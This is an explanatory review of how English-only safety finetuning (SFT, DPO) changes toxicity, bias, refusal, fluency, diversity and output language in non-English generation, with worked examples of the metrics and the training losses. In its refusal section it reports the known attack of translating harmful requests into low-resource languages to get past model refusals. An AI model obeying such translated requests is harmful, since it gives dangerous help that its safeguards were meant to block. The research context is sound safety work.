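# The trade-off between reducing harmful outputs and preserving fluency and diversity in non-English language generation

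## How models are trained to be less harmful, and what other languages can lose

Large language models can produce insults and stereotypes or help with dangerous projects, and developers give them extra training to make such output rarer. Most of this training uses English text. Its effect often carries over to other languages, but the model may then write the other language less fluently, vary its wording less, or stop using the language altogether.

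In one example from *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) gave Llama 3.1 Instruct, an open model from Meta, the start of a German text from a toxicity test set. The model continued it with toxic German. After they trained the model on English examples to make it less toxic, its continuation of the same prompt was harmless but no longer in German. Lack of exposure to German is an unlikely explanation, since German is one of eight languages that Meta deliberately covered when it trained the model to follow instructions.

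### Pretraining, finetuning and two kinds of example

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers train a language model on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. Most of this text is in English. For Llama 3, the predecessor of the model above, other languages made up only a little over 5% of some 15 trillion word pieces. The model learns languages such as German and Hindi from this text, but it also learns abuse and prejudice, because the text contains plenty of both.

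Finetuning is further training on a smaller and more selective dataset. In supervised finetuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce chosen example texts. To reduce toxicity this way, Neplenbroek and colleagues used reader comments from news websites, keeping those that fewer than a tenth of annotators had marked as toxic. In one of these comments, a reader writes that fewer buyers and more supply will bring prices down, "basic supply and demand". Training on such examples makes harmless writing more probable without showing the model what to avoid.

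Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. One prompt in the BiasDPO dataset asks for an opinion on gender sensitivity training at work. The preferred answer calls such training essential for an inclusive workplace. The rejected answer suggests that it could seem unnecessary or patronising because most professionals already understand the subject. Neither answer is abusive, but whoever wrote the pair judged the second to be biased. The model learns that judgement along with everything else in the two texts, including their tone and their use of English.

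### Toxicity, stereotypes and refusal

Researchers use "safety" to mean several different aims. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, call a model safe if it avoids harmful, illegal, toxic, dangerous or biased content while remaining useful. Three of these aims need separating, because developers use different data for each and the results differ across languages.

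Toxicity means insults, profanity, threats, and sexually explicit or otherwise abusive language. Many studies take their working definition from Perspective API, a widely used automatic classifier, which counts a comment as toxic if it is rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Research on detoxification, the reduction of toxicity, usually concerns open-ended text, where researchers give a model the beginning of a passage and examine how it continues. What counts as toxic depends on culture and context. In South-East Asia, for instance, "banana" can be an insult for a person of Asian descent who seems to have adopted Western values, and a classifier trained on American comments is unlikely to detect this use.

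Stereotype bias is a model's tendency to prefer statements or answers that fit a stereotype about a social group. A polite sentence can still express a stereotype ("women are bad drivers"), so a toxicity classifier may miss it. Debiasing data often consist of sentences with the group changed, so the model trains on "men like shopping" instead of "women like shopping".

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, such as those for instructions for committing a crime, using examples that pair such requests with refusals. Some datasets add harmless requests in similar wording, so that the model does not learn to decline everything that sounds alarming.

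These aims do not carry over to other languages equally well. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) note that detoxification and debiasing can transfer effectively across languages while refusal training does not, and they list this difference as unexplained. Researchers showed the weakness in refusal training in 2023 by translating harmful English requests into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, the translations got past the refusals of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, 79% of the time, against less than 15% for high-resource languages. GPT-4 is long out of date, but some newer models have the same weakness. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) found several open models that resist an attack in English but not in translation.

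So we can't infer much about refusals from a good result on toxicity, or vice versa. Papers also categorize harm differently, which makes them even harder to compare. In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 studies and found schemes with anywhere from one to 44 categories of harm, with inconsistent names and definitions.

### Why developers train in English

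English-only training is meant to work through cross-lingual transfer, the effect of training in one language on a model's behaviour in another. If this works, one dataset and one training run are enough for every language the model supports. Neplenbroek and colleagues say this is appealing because training in each language separately takes a lot of computing, and the datasets for doing so often exist only as translations from English.

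The second reason seems more important, at least for small models. Neplenbroek and colleagues needed about 26 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip for supervised finetuning on one of their larger datasets, using a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model frozen. A university department could repeat that for twenty languages, but obtaining twenty good datasets would be harder.

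Neuwinger and colleagues describe several obstacles to collecting harmful examples in other languages. Native speakers who will write or judge such material are expensive and slow to recruit. Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful output, gives the best data but rarely covers low-resource languages at scale. Machine translation carries over the words of an English request but misses local details, such as an extremist movement in the region or a slur that only one community uses. Generating the data with another language model often fails because that model refuses to write or translate harmful content.

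The research literature also favors English. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 safety publications from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which cover other languages more than most machine-learning conferences do. For 2024, they counted 118 papers on English alone and 35 on anything else. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Afrikaans appeared in one paper, along with about thirty other languages. Half of the English-only papers (50.6%) never stated that they studied English.

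Yong and colleagues describe the gap as widening, and in absolute numbers it did, from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024. But the share of work beyond English rose from one paper in seven in 2020 to roughly 23% in both 2023 and 2024, so "persistent" describes the imbalance better than "growing". The count includes only papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, so it will have missed some papers that use terms like "toxicity" or "bias" instead.

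Companies also offer their models in more languages than they report making them safe in. Yong and colleagues checked 24 highly ranked models with published system reports. They found that 20 supported many languages, and 5 had reported multilingual safety training and red-teaming. The true number could be higher than 5, since other companies may have done such work without reporting it.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were exclusively in English. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that many of the multilingual ones consist of machine-translated English material, and they call the assumption that safety learned in English will generalise "largely untested". Li, Yong and Bach did test it for toxicity in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024), and found that English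 DPO reduced toxicity in other languages without any training data in them. But they could only test high- and mid-resource languages, because Perspective API scores no others, so the assumption remains largely untested for the languages with the least data.

### Two meanings of diversity

The word "diversity" causes some confusion in this literature because it can mean two things. One is output diversity, which is how much a model's texts vary, either within one text or across several answers to the same prompt. A model that answers ten requests for a story with ten versions of the same story has low output diversity. The other is the range of dialects and identities that a model can express, which Welbl, Glaese and colleagues call dialect coverage and topic coverage in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021).

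*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) lists reduced output diversity and the suppression of dialect and identity-related language among the drawbacks of detoxification. A model could have either problem without the other. It might write ten very different stories, all in the standard language and none with a gay or Muslim character, or it might handle every dialect but repeat itself in each. Experiments on non-English generation mostly measure output diversity. The evidence on dialects and identities is older and comes mainly from English.

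### The English studies of 2021

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four detoxification methods on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One was finetuning on non-toxic comments. The others used a second model, trained on comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, to steer or filter GPT-2's output. All four reduced toxicity. The researchers also measured perplexity, which is roughly how poorly a model predicts a text, on harmless tweets. Under one of the steering methods, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 for tweets in White-aligned English (the paper's term) and by a factor of 4.3 for tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Before detoxification, perplexity was already about three times as high for African American English as for White-aligned English, and at the strongest setting of another method the ratio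 approached 400.

Crowdworkers also compared continuations from the detoxified models with those of the original, and found that the detoxified ones strayed from the topic more when the prompt was in African American English. Xu and colleagues trace this to the labels. Annotators unfamiliar with the dialect misjudge it as toxic, and many toxic comments are attacks on minorities, so words for minorities become associated with toxicity. Training against toxicity then pushes the model away from both the dialect and those words. Part of the general rise in perplexity probably comes from training on website comments and testing on tweets, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

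Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, instead removed toxic documents before pretraining. Their strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. A model of 1.4 billion parameters trained on those documents predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model with less than a third of the parameters. Prediction error rose by only 7% on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 34% on those most likely to be, where worse prediction is largely the aim. When people rated the generated text for grammar, comprehensibility and consistency with the prompt, the detoxified models came within four percentage points of the original.

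The damage to coverage is harder to dismiss, because error rose more for text about female actors than about male ones, and more for African American English than for White-aligned English. The results also reflected the classifier's tendencies, as 30.2% of the strictly filtered model's outputs that still scored as probably toxic contained the word "gay". Welbl and colleagues warned against assuming that any of these findings would hold for models in other languages.

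Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, compared five methods for reducing stereotypes in GPT-2 and three other English models. The method that reduced GPT-2's gender stereotyping most on one standard test also more than doubled its perplexity on Wikipedia text, from 30.2 to 65.5. The improvement is doubtful because the test measures how often a model rates a stereotypical sentence as more likely than its opposite, and a model choosing at random would get the ideal score of 50%. A model can therefore look less biased by becoming worse at language. Another method, which discourages biased wording during generation, lowered the stereotype score somewhat and raised perplexity only to 31.9. Meade and colleagues add that many of the methods cannot reduce gender bias in languages with grammatical gender, such as French.

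Xu and colleagues had found bias in toxicity labels, and later work found a similar bias in preference training, a newer stage in which reward models score candidate answers. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) showed that these models matched human preferences less accurately for African American Language than for mainstream English, by 4% on average, and often scored texts in the dialect lower.

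Neplenbroek and colleagues compared supervised and preference training for reducing both toxicity and stereotypes. They tested the models in twenty languages and recorded whether each model still answered in the language of the prompt. The earlier studies used only English prompts, so they could not detect a model falling back on English. Dan and colleagues expect low-resource languages to suffer most, with models drifting towards generic, formal or English-like text because they are weaker in these languages. This is a plausible inference from other people's results, but Dan and colleagues did not test it experimentally.

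## How harm, fluency, diversity and output language are measured

Researchers have to measure harm, fluency, diversity and output language separately to find out whether making a model less harmful also makes its text more generic or more like English. They automate nearly all of this because there is so much text. Testing one model on 1,000 prompts in each of 17 languages, with 25 continuations per prompt, produces 425,000 texts. Every automatic measure misses some problems, and some measures overlap, so one change in a model's behaviour can look like two separate changes.

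### Toxicity

The usual prompts come from *RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024), a test set in 28 languages. The team began with 1,000 English prompts from Reddit. About half were openly toxic, and the rest looked milder but had led to toxic completions. Professional translators adapted the prompts to each culture, for example by replacing George Washington with Toussaint Louverture in Haitian French. The team also added 50 to 100 local prompts for most languages. These had to be free of profanity, hard to translate into English, and able to lead to something that would offend a native speaker. In Thailand, where criticising the royal family can have legal consequences, even a question about a monarch's role might lead to an offensive completion. Some other studies use simpler prompts. For example, *From One to Many* (2024) used Google Translate to translate 600 English sentences.

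In a typical test, the model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each at most 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). It picks its words partly at random, so the continuations differ. Perspective API then gives each one a score from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely a reader is to find it toxic. Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts:

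EMT = (1/N) × (max₁ + max₂ + … + max_N)

Here N is the number of prompts and max₁ is the highest score among the continuations of the first prompt. EMT uses the maximum because a model that abuses its users once in 25 attempts is still a problem. But EMT doesn't measure how often the abuse occurs. If one continuation scores 0.90 and the other 24 score 0.02, the maximum is 0.90 and the average is 0.055. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach) therefore also reports the average and the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5.

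Maximum toxicity also depends on how many continuations are scored. This matters when a model switches language, because Neplenbroek and colleagues count only continuations in the language of the prompt. Suppose each German continuation has an independent 3% chance of being toxic. The chance of at least one toxic text is 53% among 25 continuations and 26% among 10. A model that switched to English in 15 of 25 cases would then appear about half as toxic in German, even though each German continuation was as likely to be toxic as before. Neplenbroek and colleagues checked for this by recalculating toxicity with all continuations included. The average never changed by more than 0.05, so the problem was small in their experiment.

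The 20-token limit may also favour some languages. Tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, split some languages into many more pieces than others, so 20 tokens of Hindi may contain less text than 20 tokens of English and be less likely to include an insult.

### The errors and closure of Perspective API

Perspective API, run by Google subsidiary Jigsaw, is still available as of early December 2026 but will close on 31 December. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, users will get no direct help in moving to another tool. Once the API closes, nobody will be able to repeat the measurements behind most of the published results on multilingual toxicity.

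Perspective scores were already difficult to reproduce, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without numbering the versions. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, report that the number of toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, the English collection behind RTP-LX, fell by 49% when researchers rescored it with a later version. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. It is therefore risky to compare toxicity figures from papers written in different years, but comparing one model before and after training is fairly safe if the researchers score both sets of texts at about the same time.

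The classifier's errors also differ by language. Hartmann and colleagues cite one study in which the classifier rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and another in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. In *Aya Model* (2024), researchers translated harmless English prompts into other languages, and the classifier flagged about 5% more of them in German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese than in the other languages. So it seems to miss some Hindi abuse and flag some harmless Hindi, although the translations may have made some prompts ruder. If the classifier misses much of the abuse in a language, a model's measured toxicity in that language will be low even before training, and training will seem to achieve little.

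Perspective API also scores each text without its context, so a continuation such as "and I mean every word of it" looks harmless even if the prompt contains a death threat. Another weakness is that the classifier and some of the training data both come from Jigsaw. Neplenbroek and colleagues took the non-toxic news comments for supervised finetuning from a Jigsaw dataset, so the training examples and the test probably share a definition of toxicity.

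Perspective API has no obvious replacement. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, covers seven languages, compared with Perspective API's eighteen, and that OpenAI can change the model behind its free moderation service without changing the name. Newer open classifiers such as Llama Guard take their definition of harm from a written instruction, so their results depend on who wrote it. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective API's scores for 5.9 million existing texts. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new classifier with Perspective API, but not to score a new model's output.

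### Stereotypes and refusals

Most tests of stereotype bias don't require the model to write anything. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet use pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "women are bad drivers" and "men are bad drivers". The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotypical sentence a higher probability, and the ideal score is 50%.

A model can reach a misleading score of 50 by guessing at random. It could also reach 50 by always preferring the stereotype about women and never the one about immigrants, if the test had equal numbers of both. The stereotypes are common American ones, translated into the other languages, so a good score in Korean is little evidence that a model lacks prejudices specific to Korea.

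A third test, MBBQ, uses multiple-choice questions in Dutch, Spanish and Turkish. Some questions don't contain enough information to answer, and the right choice is to say so. For these, the bias score is the number of answers that fit the stereotype minus the number that go against it, divided by the number of questions. The ideal score is 0, but a model that fits the stereotype in half its answers and goes against it in the other half also gets 0, though every answer is wrong. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that scores from different bias tests correlate poorly, so a claim that a model has become less biased is hard to interpret unless it names the test.

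Studies of refusal training use two rates. The harmful-response rate, often called the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model declines. Researchers need both because a model that declines everything has a harmful-response rate of zero. Poor language skills can also lower the harmful-response rate, because a model that responds to a dangerous request in Hausa with gibberish has not given a harmful answer.

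### Fluency as predictability

The standard automatic measure of fluency is perplexity. A second language model, the scorer, reads the prompt and then the continuation, and gives each token a probability based on everything before it. For a continuation of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10, the same as for a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Unlikely tokens raise it quickly. In a four-token text, lowering one token's probability from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the perplexity from 10 to about 32.

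Li, Yong and Bach use mT5-XL as the scorer, as do Neplenbroek and colleagues. Google trained this model on about a hundred languages, so one scorer can cover the whole experiment. It is also a better choice than having each model score its own text, which would be predictable to that model. However, mT5-XL was trained to fill gaps in text, not to continue it, and it works much better in some languages than others, so its scores are more useful for comparisons than as absolute measures of quality.

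Both studies report the median perplexity, because a few broken texts can produce enormous values. If nine continuations have a perplexity of 20 and the tenth has 5,000, the mean is 518 and the median is 20. The median better describes a typical text, but it would hardly change if training made a model write nonsense a tenth of the time.

Perplexities in different languages are not comparable, because the formula divides by the number of tokens. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) compared 50 small models covering ten languages and five vocabulary sizes, and found that perplexity was lower when the tokeniser split the same content into more tokens (rank correlation −0.93). In extreme cases, a tokeniser splits an unfamiliar script into single bytes, which can give a model a low perplexity in a language it models poorly.

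*Apples to Apples?* recommends adding up the surprise over a whole sentence and comparing sentences with the same meaning. This works for translations but not for continuations, because a model writes something different in each language. Even with translations, the translator's choice of words can change which language looks easier to model. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) illustrate this with invented numbers in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*. A Spanish sentence asking whether someone plays chess has a perplexity of 20, while its English translation has 22 if it begins "Do you know how to" and 18 if it begins "Can you".

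A sound comparison uses texts in one language from before and after training. Even then, averages over many languages need some care, because a rise from 60 to 66 in one language adds three times as much to the average as a rise from 20 to 22 in another, although both are 10% increases.

Perplexity also falls when text repeats itself. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) repeated whole texts two, three and four times, and perplexity fell as the texts got worse. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) used Llama 3.1 8B to score its outputs, found that perplexity did not match coherence, and gave the results little weight. *RangeSWA* (2026) reports perplexity alongside a measure of vocabulary and a count of repeated four-word sequences, which seems a sensible minimum.

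### Why abusive prompts distort perplexity

Li, Yong and Bach measured perplexity on continuations of RTP-LX prompts. Many of these prompts are abusive. Li, Yong and Bach say that around 40% contain toxic words, while de Wynter and colleagues found an average of 24% when they matched the prompts against a list of such words.

After a string of insults, another insult is the most predictable continuation. A detoxified model might instead close the quotation and write that the neighbours shut their windows. The scoring model assigns this continuation a lower probability, so perplexity rises even though the writing is no worse. Li, Yong and Bach offer this explanation for why perplexity rose as toxicity fell in their study.

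A single unlikely token could raise perplexity substantially. Suppose the scorer gives each of 20 tokens a probability of 0.1, for a perplexity of 10. If the first token, where the text turns away from the abuse, gets 0.001 instead and the other 19 stay the same, perplexity rises by 26% to 12.6. Li, Yong and Bach measured about the same percentage increase for mGPT, one of their models. The change of direction may not have caused all of that increase, but an increase of this size can occur without any loss of fluency.

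Neplenbroek and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring fluency on neutral prompts. They took 1,000 sentences per language (645 for Maltese), such as "The door was already open," from Tatoeba, a collection of simple sentences and their translations. The models continued each sentence for up to 100 tokens. A polite continuation is expected after such a prompt, so a rise in perplexity is stronger evidence of lost fluency. But the sentences contain no request, so a model trained to follow instructions may simply repeat them.

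### Counting different words

Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of such sequences. Li, Yong and Bach use it for sequences of one, two and three words. Neplenbroek and colleagues use the new-word share, the proportion of the different words in a continuation that did not occur in the prompt. The two can disagree completely. Take the prompt "La puerta estaba abierta" (the door was open) and two possible continuations:

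| | Continuation A | Continuation B |
|---|---|---|
| Text | la puerta estaba abierta y la puerta estaba abierta | entonces entraron dos gatos y entonces entraron dos gatos |
| Total words | 9 | 9 |
| Different words | 5 | 5 |
| Distinct-1 | 5/9 | 5/9 |
| Different words not in the prompt | 1 ("y") | 5 |
| New-word share | 20% | 100% |

Text A repeats the prompt twice, and in text B the statement that two cats then came in appears twice. Distinct-1 measures the repetition within each text but doesn't distinguish words copied from the prompt from new ones. New-word share reflects the copying in A but not the repetition in B, which gets a perfect score.

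Copying also lowers perplexity. The scorer uses the prompt as context, so it assigns higher probability to the words of A than to those of B. If training stops a model from copying its prompts, its perplexity and its new-word share will both tend to rise. A paper would then report a loss of fluency and a gain in diversity, although both results come from the same change in the model.

The scores Neplenbroek and colleagues recorded before their own finetuning suggest that this is a practical problem. The scores are averages over the non-English languages, and the last column gives the percentage of correct answers on a knowledge test.

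| Instruction-tuned model | Perplexity | New-word share (%) | Global-MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 27.4 | 32.4 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | 30.5 | 56.0 |
| Aya 23 8B | 33.0 | 22.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.1 | 33.8 | 52.7 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 49.6 | 46.3 | 54.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.0 | 51.4 | 45.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.5 | 60.1 | 63.4 |

The models with higher perplexity mostly have a higher new-word share too. Gemma 2 9B has the highest perplexity of the seven but also answered the most questions correctly, so it seems more likely that it copies the prompt less than that it writes less fluently. A five-word prompt can supply only five different words, so a continuation with a new-word share of 22%, the average for Aya 23, can't contain more than about six different words. Much of what Aya 23 wrote must have been close to a copy of the prompt.

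Word counts also depend on grammar. "Las puertas estaban abiertas" is just the plural of the Spanish prompt, but the two sentences share no words, so the new-word share is 100%. In English, the share is 50% when "the door was open" is followed by "the doors were open". Polish, Turkish and Finnish have many more endings than Spanish. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so a program must first split the text into words.

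Distinct-n also tends to fall as a text gets longer, because common words recur. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, had 50 answers per prompt from each model but only about three from people. Pooling the answers would have made the models look repetitive just because they had given more answers. So the researchers compared answers two at a time, and counted shared four-character sequences so that the method would also work in Chinese and Japanese.

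Their main measure uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A separate model converts each answer into an embedding, and the researchers average the similarity between embeddings over all pairs of answers. High similarity means low diversity. Near-duplicate answers should score as highly similar even when they share few words, as with the plural above. This score measures variety between answers, whereas new-word share is calculated for one continuation at a time and would not show that a model gave the same fresh answer 50 times.

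Embeddings have their own biases, so Davey and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other embedding models and with the character sequences. Every method showed that repeated answers from one model vary less than answers from different people. But the embeddings and the character sequences ranked the languages differently by the size of this gap, except that it was always smallest in Basque. The smallest models also looked diverse in Japanese and Basque because their answers were incoherent, so a high diversity score is desirable only if the text also makes sense.

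### Output language and the answers left out

Neplenbroek and colleagues measure language consistency with a procedure from *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024). The procedure uses fastText, a program that identifies the language of a text. In the original version, fastText checks each line of more than four words separately, and an answer passes only if all of these lines are in the right language. The procedure skips shorter lines because fastText is less reliable on them.

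A line can pass the first test and still contain foreign words. Marchisio and colleagues' second test searches for English words in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese text. In languages with a Latin script, it looks only for non-Latin characters, so it misses an English word in a German sentence. Neither test can detect German words in an English word order. The drift towards English-like text that Dan and colleagues expect could therefore happen in many European languages without affecting these scores.

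Researchers usually measure fluency and diversity only on outputs in the right language. They have little choice, since mT5-XL would give fluent English a good score even when the prompt was in Hindi. But this creates a selection effect. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 Hindi prompts in Hindi before training and only 20 afterwards, and those 20 answers are as fluent as before. Measured fluency would not change, even though 80 of the 100 answers would now be in the wrong language.

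Marchisio and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model answers one of 100 Arabic prompts in Arabic and the other 99 in English. Its score for avoiding stray English words is 100%, because that score covers only the Arabic answer. They therefore also report the harmonic mean of the two pass rates, here 1% and 100%, which is about 2%.

Neplenbroek and colleagues compare only continuations that were in the right language both before and after training, and they exclude languages in which fewer than 10% of continuations qualify. This keeps the prompts the same across the comparison, but it also removes the languages with the most damage, and the remaining prompts may be the easier ones. Fluency results should therefore be reported alongside the language consistency figure.

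### Judges, native speakers and knowledge tests

Another way to measure fluency is to have a model grade the text. Dan and colleagues describe an older variant in which a classifier labels each sentence as acceptable or not, and the score is the percentage of acceptable sentences. This kind of grader can give a low score to repetitive text that would do well on perplexity. But it must be proficient in the language, and a model that writes poor Hausa may also fail to detect it.

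De Wynter and colleagues tested ten models as judges of harm by having them label the RTP-LX prompts and comparing the labels with those of human annotators. This is a different task, but the results give some reason for caution. The models recognised violence, insults and sexual content fairly well, but did poorly on biased remarks and microaggressions (small, often indirect slights). Llama Guard had the highest raw agreement with the annotators but came close to last on weighted kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. The two measures can differ this much because a judge can often be right by giving the most common label every time. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest on weighted kappa. All ten models are from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may be much better, but a judge that is accurate in English still may not be accurate in other languages.

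Ratings by native speakers remain the most direct evidence of fluency, and Dan and colleagues consider manual judgement essential. A native speaker can notice a stiff register or a phrase translated too literally from English, which no automatic measure here would reliably catch. However, such ratings are expensive, and raters disagree. The RTP-LX annotators had written guidelines and could ask questions, but their average weighted kappa on harm was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. If ratings of fluency are as noisy, a study with two or three raters can detect only large differences.

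Some papers also use knowledge tests to show that training has done no damage. Global-MMLU, for example, has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, translated professionally for some languages and by machine for others. The model only has to pick an option, so it could keep its score while losing the ability to write a natural paragraph. Li, Yong and Bach found that scores on three such tests hardly changed after English DPO, although perplexity rose. They tested only BLOOM-7.1B, an older open model, in four languages. Before the training, it scored between 27% and 29% on one of the three tests, a multilingual version of MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%, so it had very little knowledge to lose.

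## What the training objectives predict

Finetuning adjusts a model's parameters to lower a number called the loss. Supervised finetuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) use different losses, but both depend only on the texts in the training data. We can work out from the formulas what English training pushes a model towards, and which changes in its German or Hindi would not affect the loss.

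### Imitating harmless text

For a prompt x and a chosen text y of n tokens, the SFT loss is:

L_SFT = −(ln π(y₁ | x) + ln π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁))

Here π is the model in training, and π(y₂ | x, y₁) is the probability it gives the second token after reading the prompt and the first token. The sum is the logarithm of the whole text's probability, so the loss falls as the chosen text becomes more likely. For a text of four tokens, the loss is 9.2 if each token has a probability of 0.1, and 2.8 if each has a probability of 0.5.

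The formula has no term for harmful text. Insults become less likely only because the probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, so raising the probability of the chosen texts lowers the total probability of the rest. The formula also doesn't separate harmlessness from the language, register and topic of the chosen texts, so the model learns those too.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, measured these side effects. They finetuned six models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 English prompts with preferred answers, and tracked the probability of other answers to 500 of the prompts. At first, unrelated English sentences and the answers that annotators had rejected became slightly more likely, although SFT never used the rejected answers. Both later became less likely, while random strings of English words became less likely from the start. Ren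 and Sutherland explain that each update makes texts that resemble the training text more likely and everything else less likely, and that the resemblance matters most early on. A fluent insult resembles a fluent harmless comment in many ways, so a short run of SFT could make some insults more likely.

### Preferring one answer to another

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced this loss for a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻:

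L_DPO = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − ln(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x))])

The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The expression in square brackets measures how much more strongly the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than the reference model does. Multiplying it by β, a constant that the developer chooses, gives the scaled margin.

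The table shows an invented example with β = 0.1. Both outcomes after training have the same loss.

| | Log-probability of preferred answer | Log-probability of rejected answer | Scaled margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −42 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After training, outcome A | −46 | −70 | 2.2 | 0.105 |
| After training, outcome B | −38 | −62 | 2.2 | 0.105 |

In outcome A, the preferred answer's log-probability fell by 6 and the rejected answer's by 28, a difference of 22, which gives a margin of 2.2. The loss is therefore low, even though the preferred answer is now about 400 times less likely (e⁶ ≈ 403). In outcome B, the preferred answer is about seven times more likely. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between these two changes, so it does not favour B over A, or a well-written pair of answers over a clumsy one.

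Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, blame this property for the poor Hausa their models wrote after DPO.

The gradient on a preference pair shrinks as the pair's margin grows. It is proportional to σ(−margin), which falls from 0.5 before training to 0.1 at a margin of 2.2. But it never reaches zero, so a long training run keeps pushing down the rejected answer's probability.

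### Where the lost probability goes

Outcome A is common in practice. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained the 410-million-parameter Pythia model on English dialogues from the Anthropic-HH dataset. The average log-probability fell by 11.9 for preferred answers, 26.4 for rejected answers, and 27.6 for unrelated answers, which do not appear in the loss. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred answers also become less likely on test prompts, not just on training examples.

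If all of these answers lose probability, something else must gain it. Ren and Sutherland call their explanation the squeezing effect. A model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. When training lowers an unwanted token, it raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the likeliest token benefits most. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.299 and 0.001, and training takes one large step against the third:

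| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest token | 0.700 | 0.777 |
| Another reasonable token | 0.299 | 0.222 |
| Unwanted token | 0.001 | 0.0002 |

Because the unwanted token had almost no probability to lose, nearly all of the gain came from the reasonable alternative. In an experiment by Ren and Sutherland, the log-probability of the text made up of the model's likeliest tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, while the other answers they tracked became less likely. They suggest that this could make a model repeat phrases. The effect is strongest when the rejected answer was already unlikely, as it often is when people or other models wrote it. The effect should therefore be weaker in on-policy training, which uses answers the model has just generated.

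Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trace the fall in the probability of preferred answers to pairs of answers that the model represents too similarly. They trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while that of "Yes" rose. Each update moves the model in a direction set by the difference between its internal representations of the two answers. What "No" and "Never" share, including their negative meaning, largely cancels out, and the remainder can point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

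Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but its refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the preference pairs, both answers were refusals, so training often made one refusal less likely in order to favour another. When the researchers trained on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers, refusals increased.

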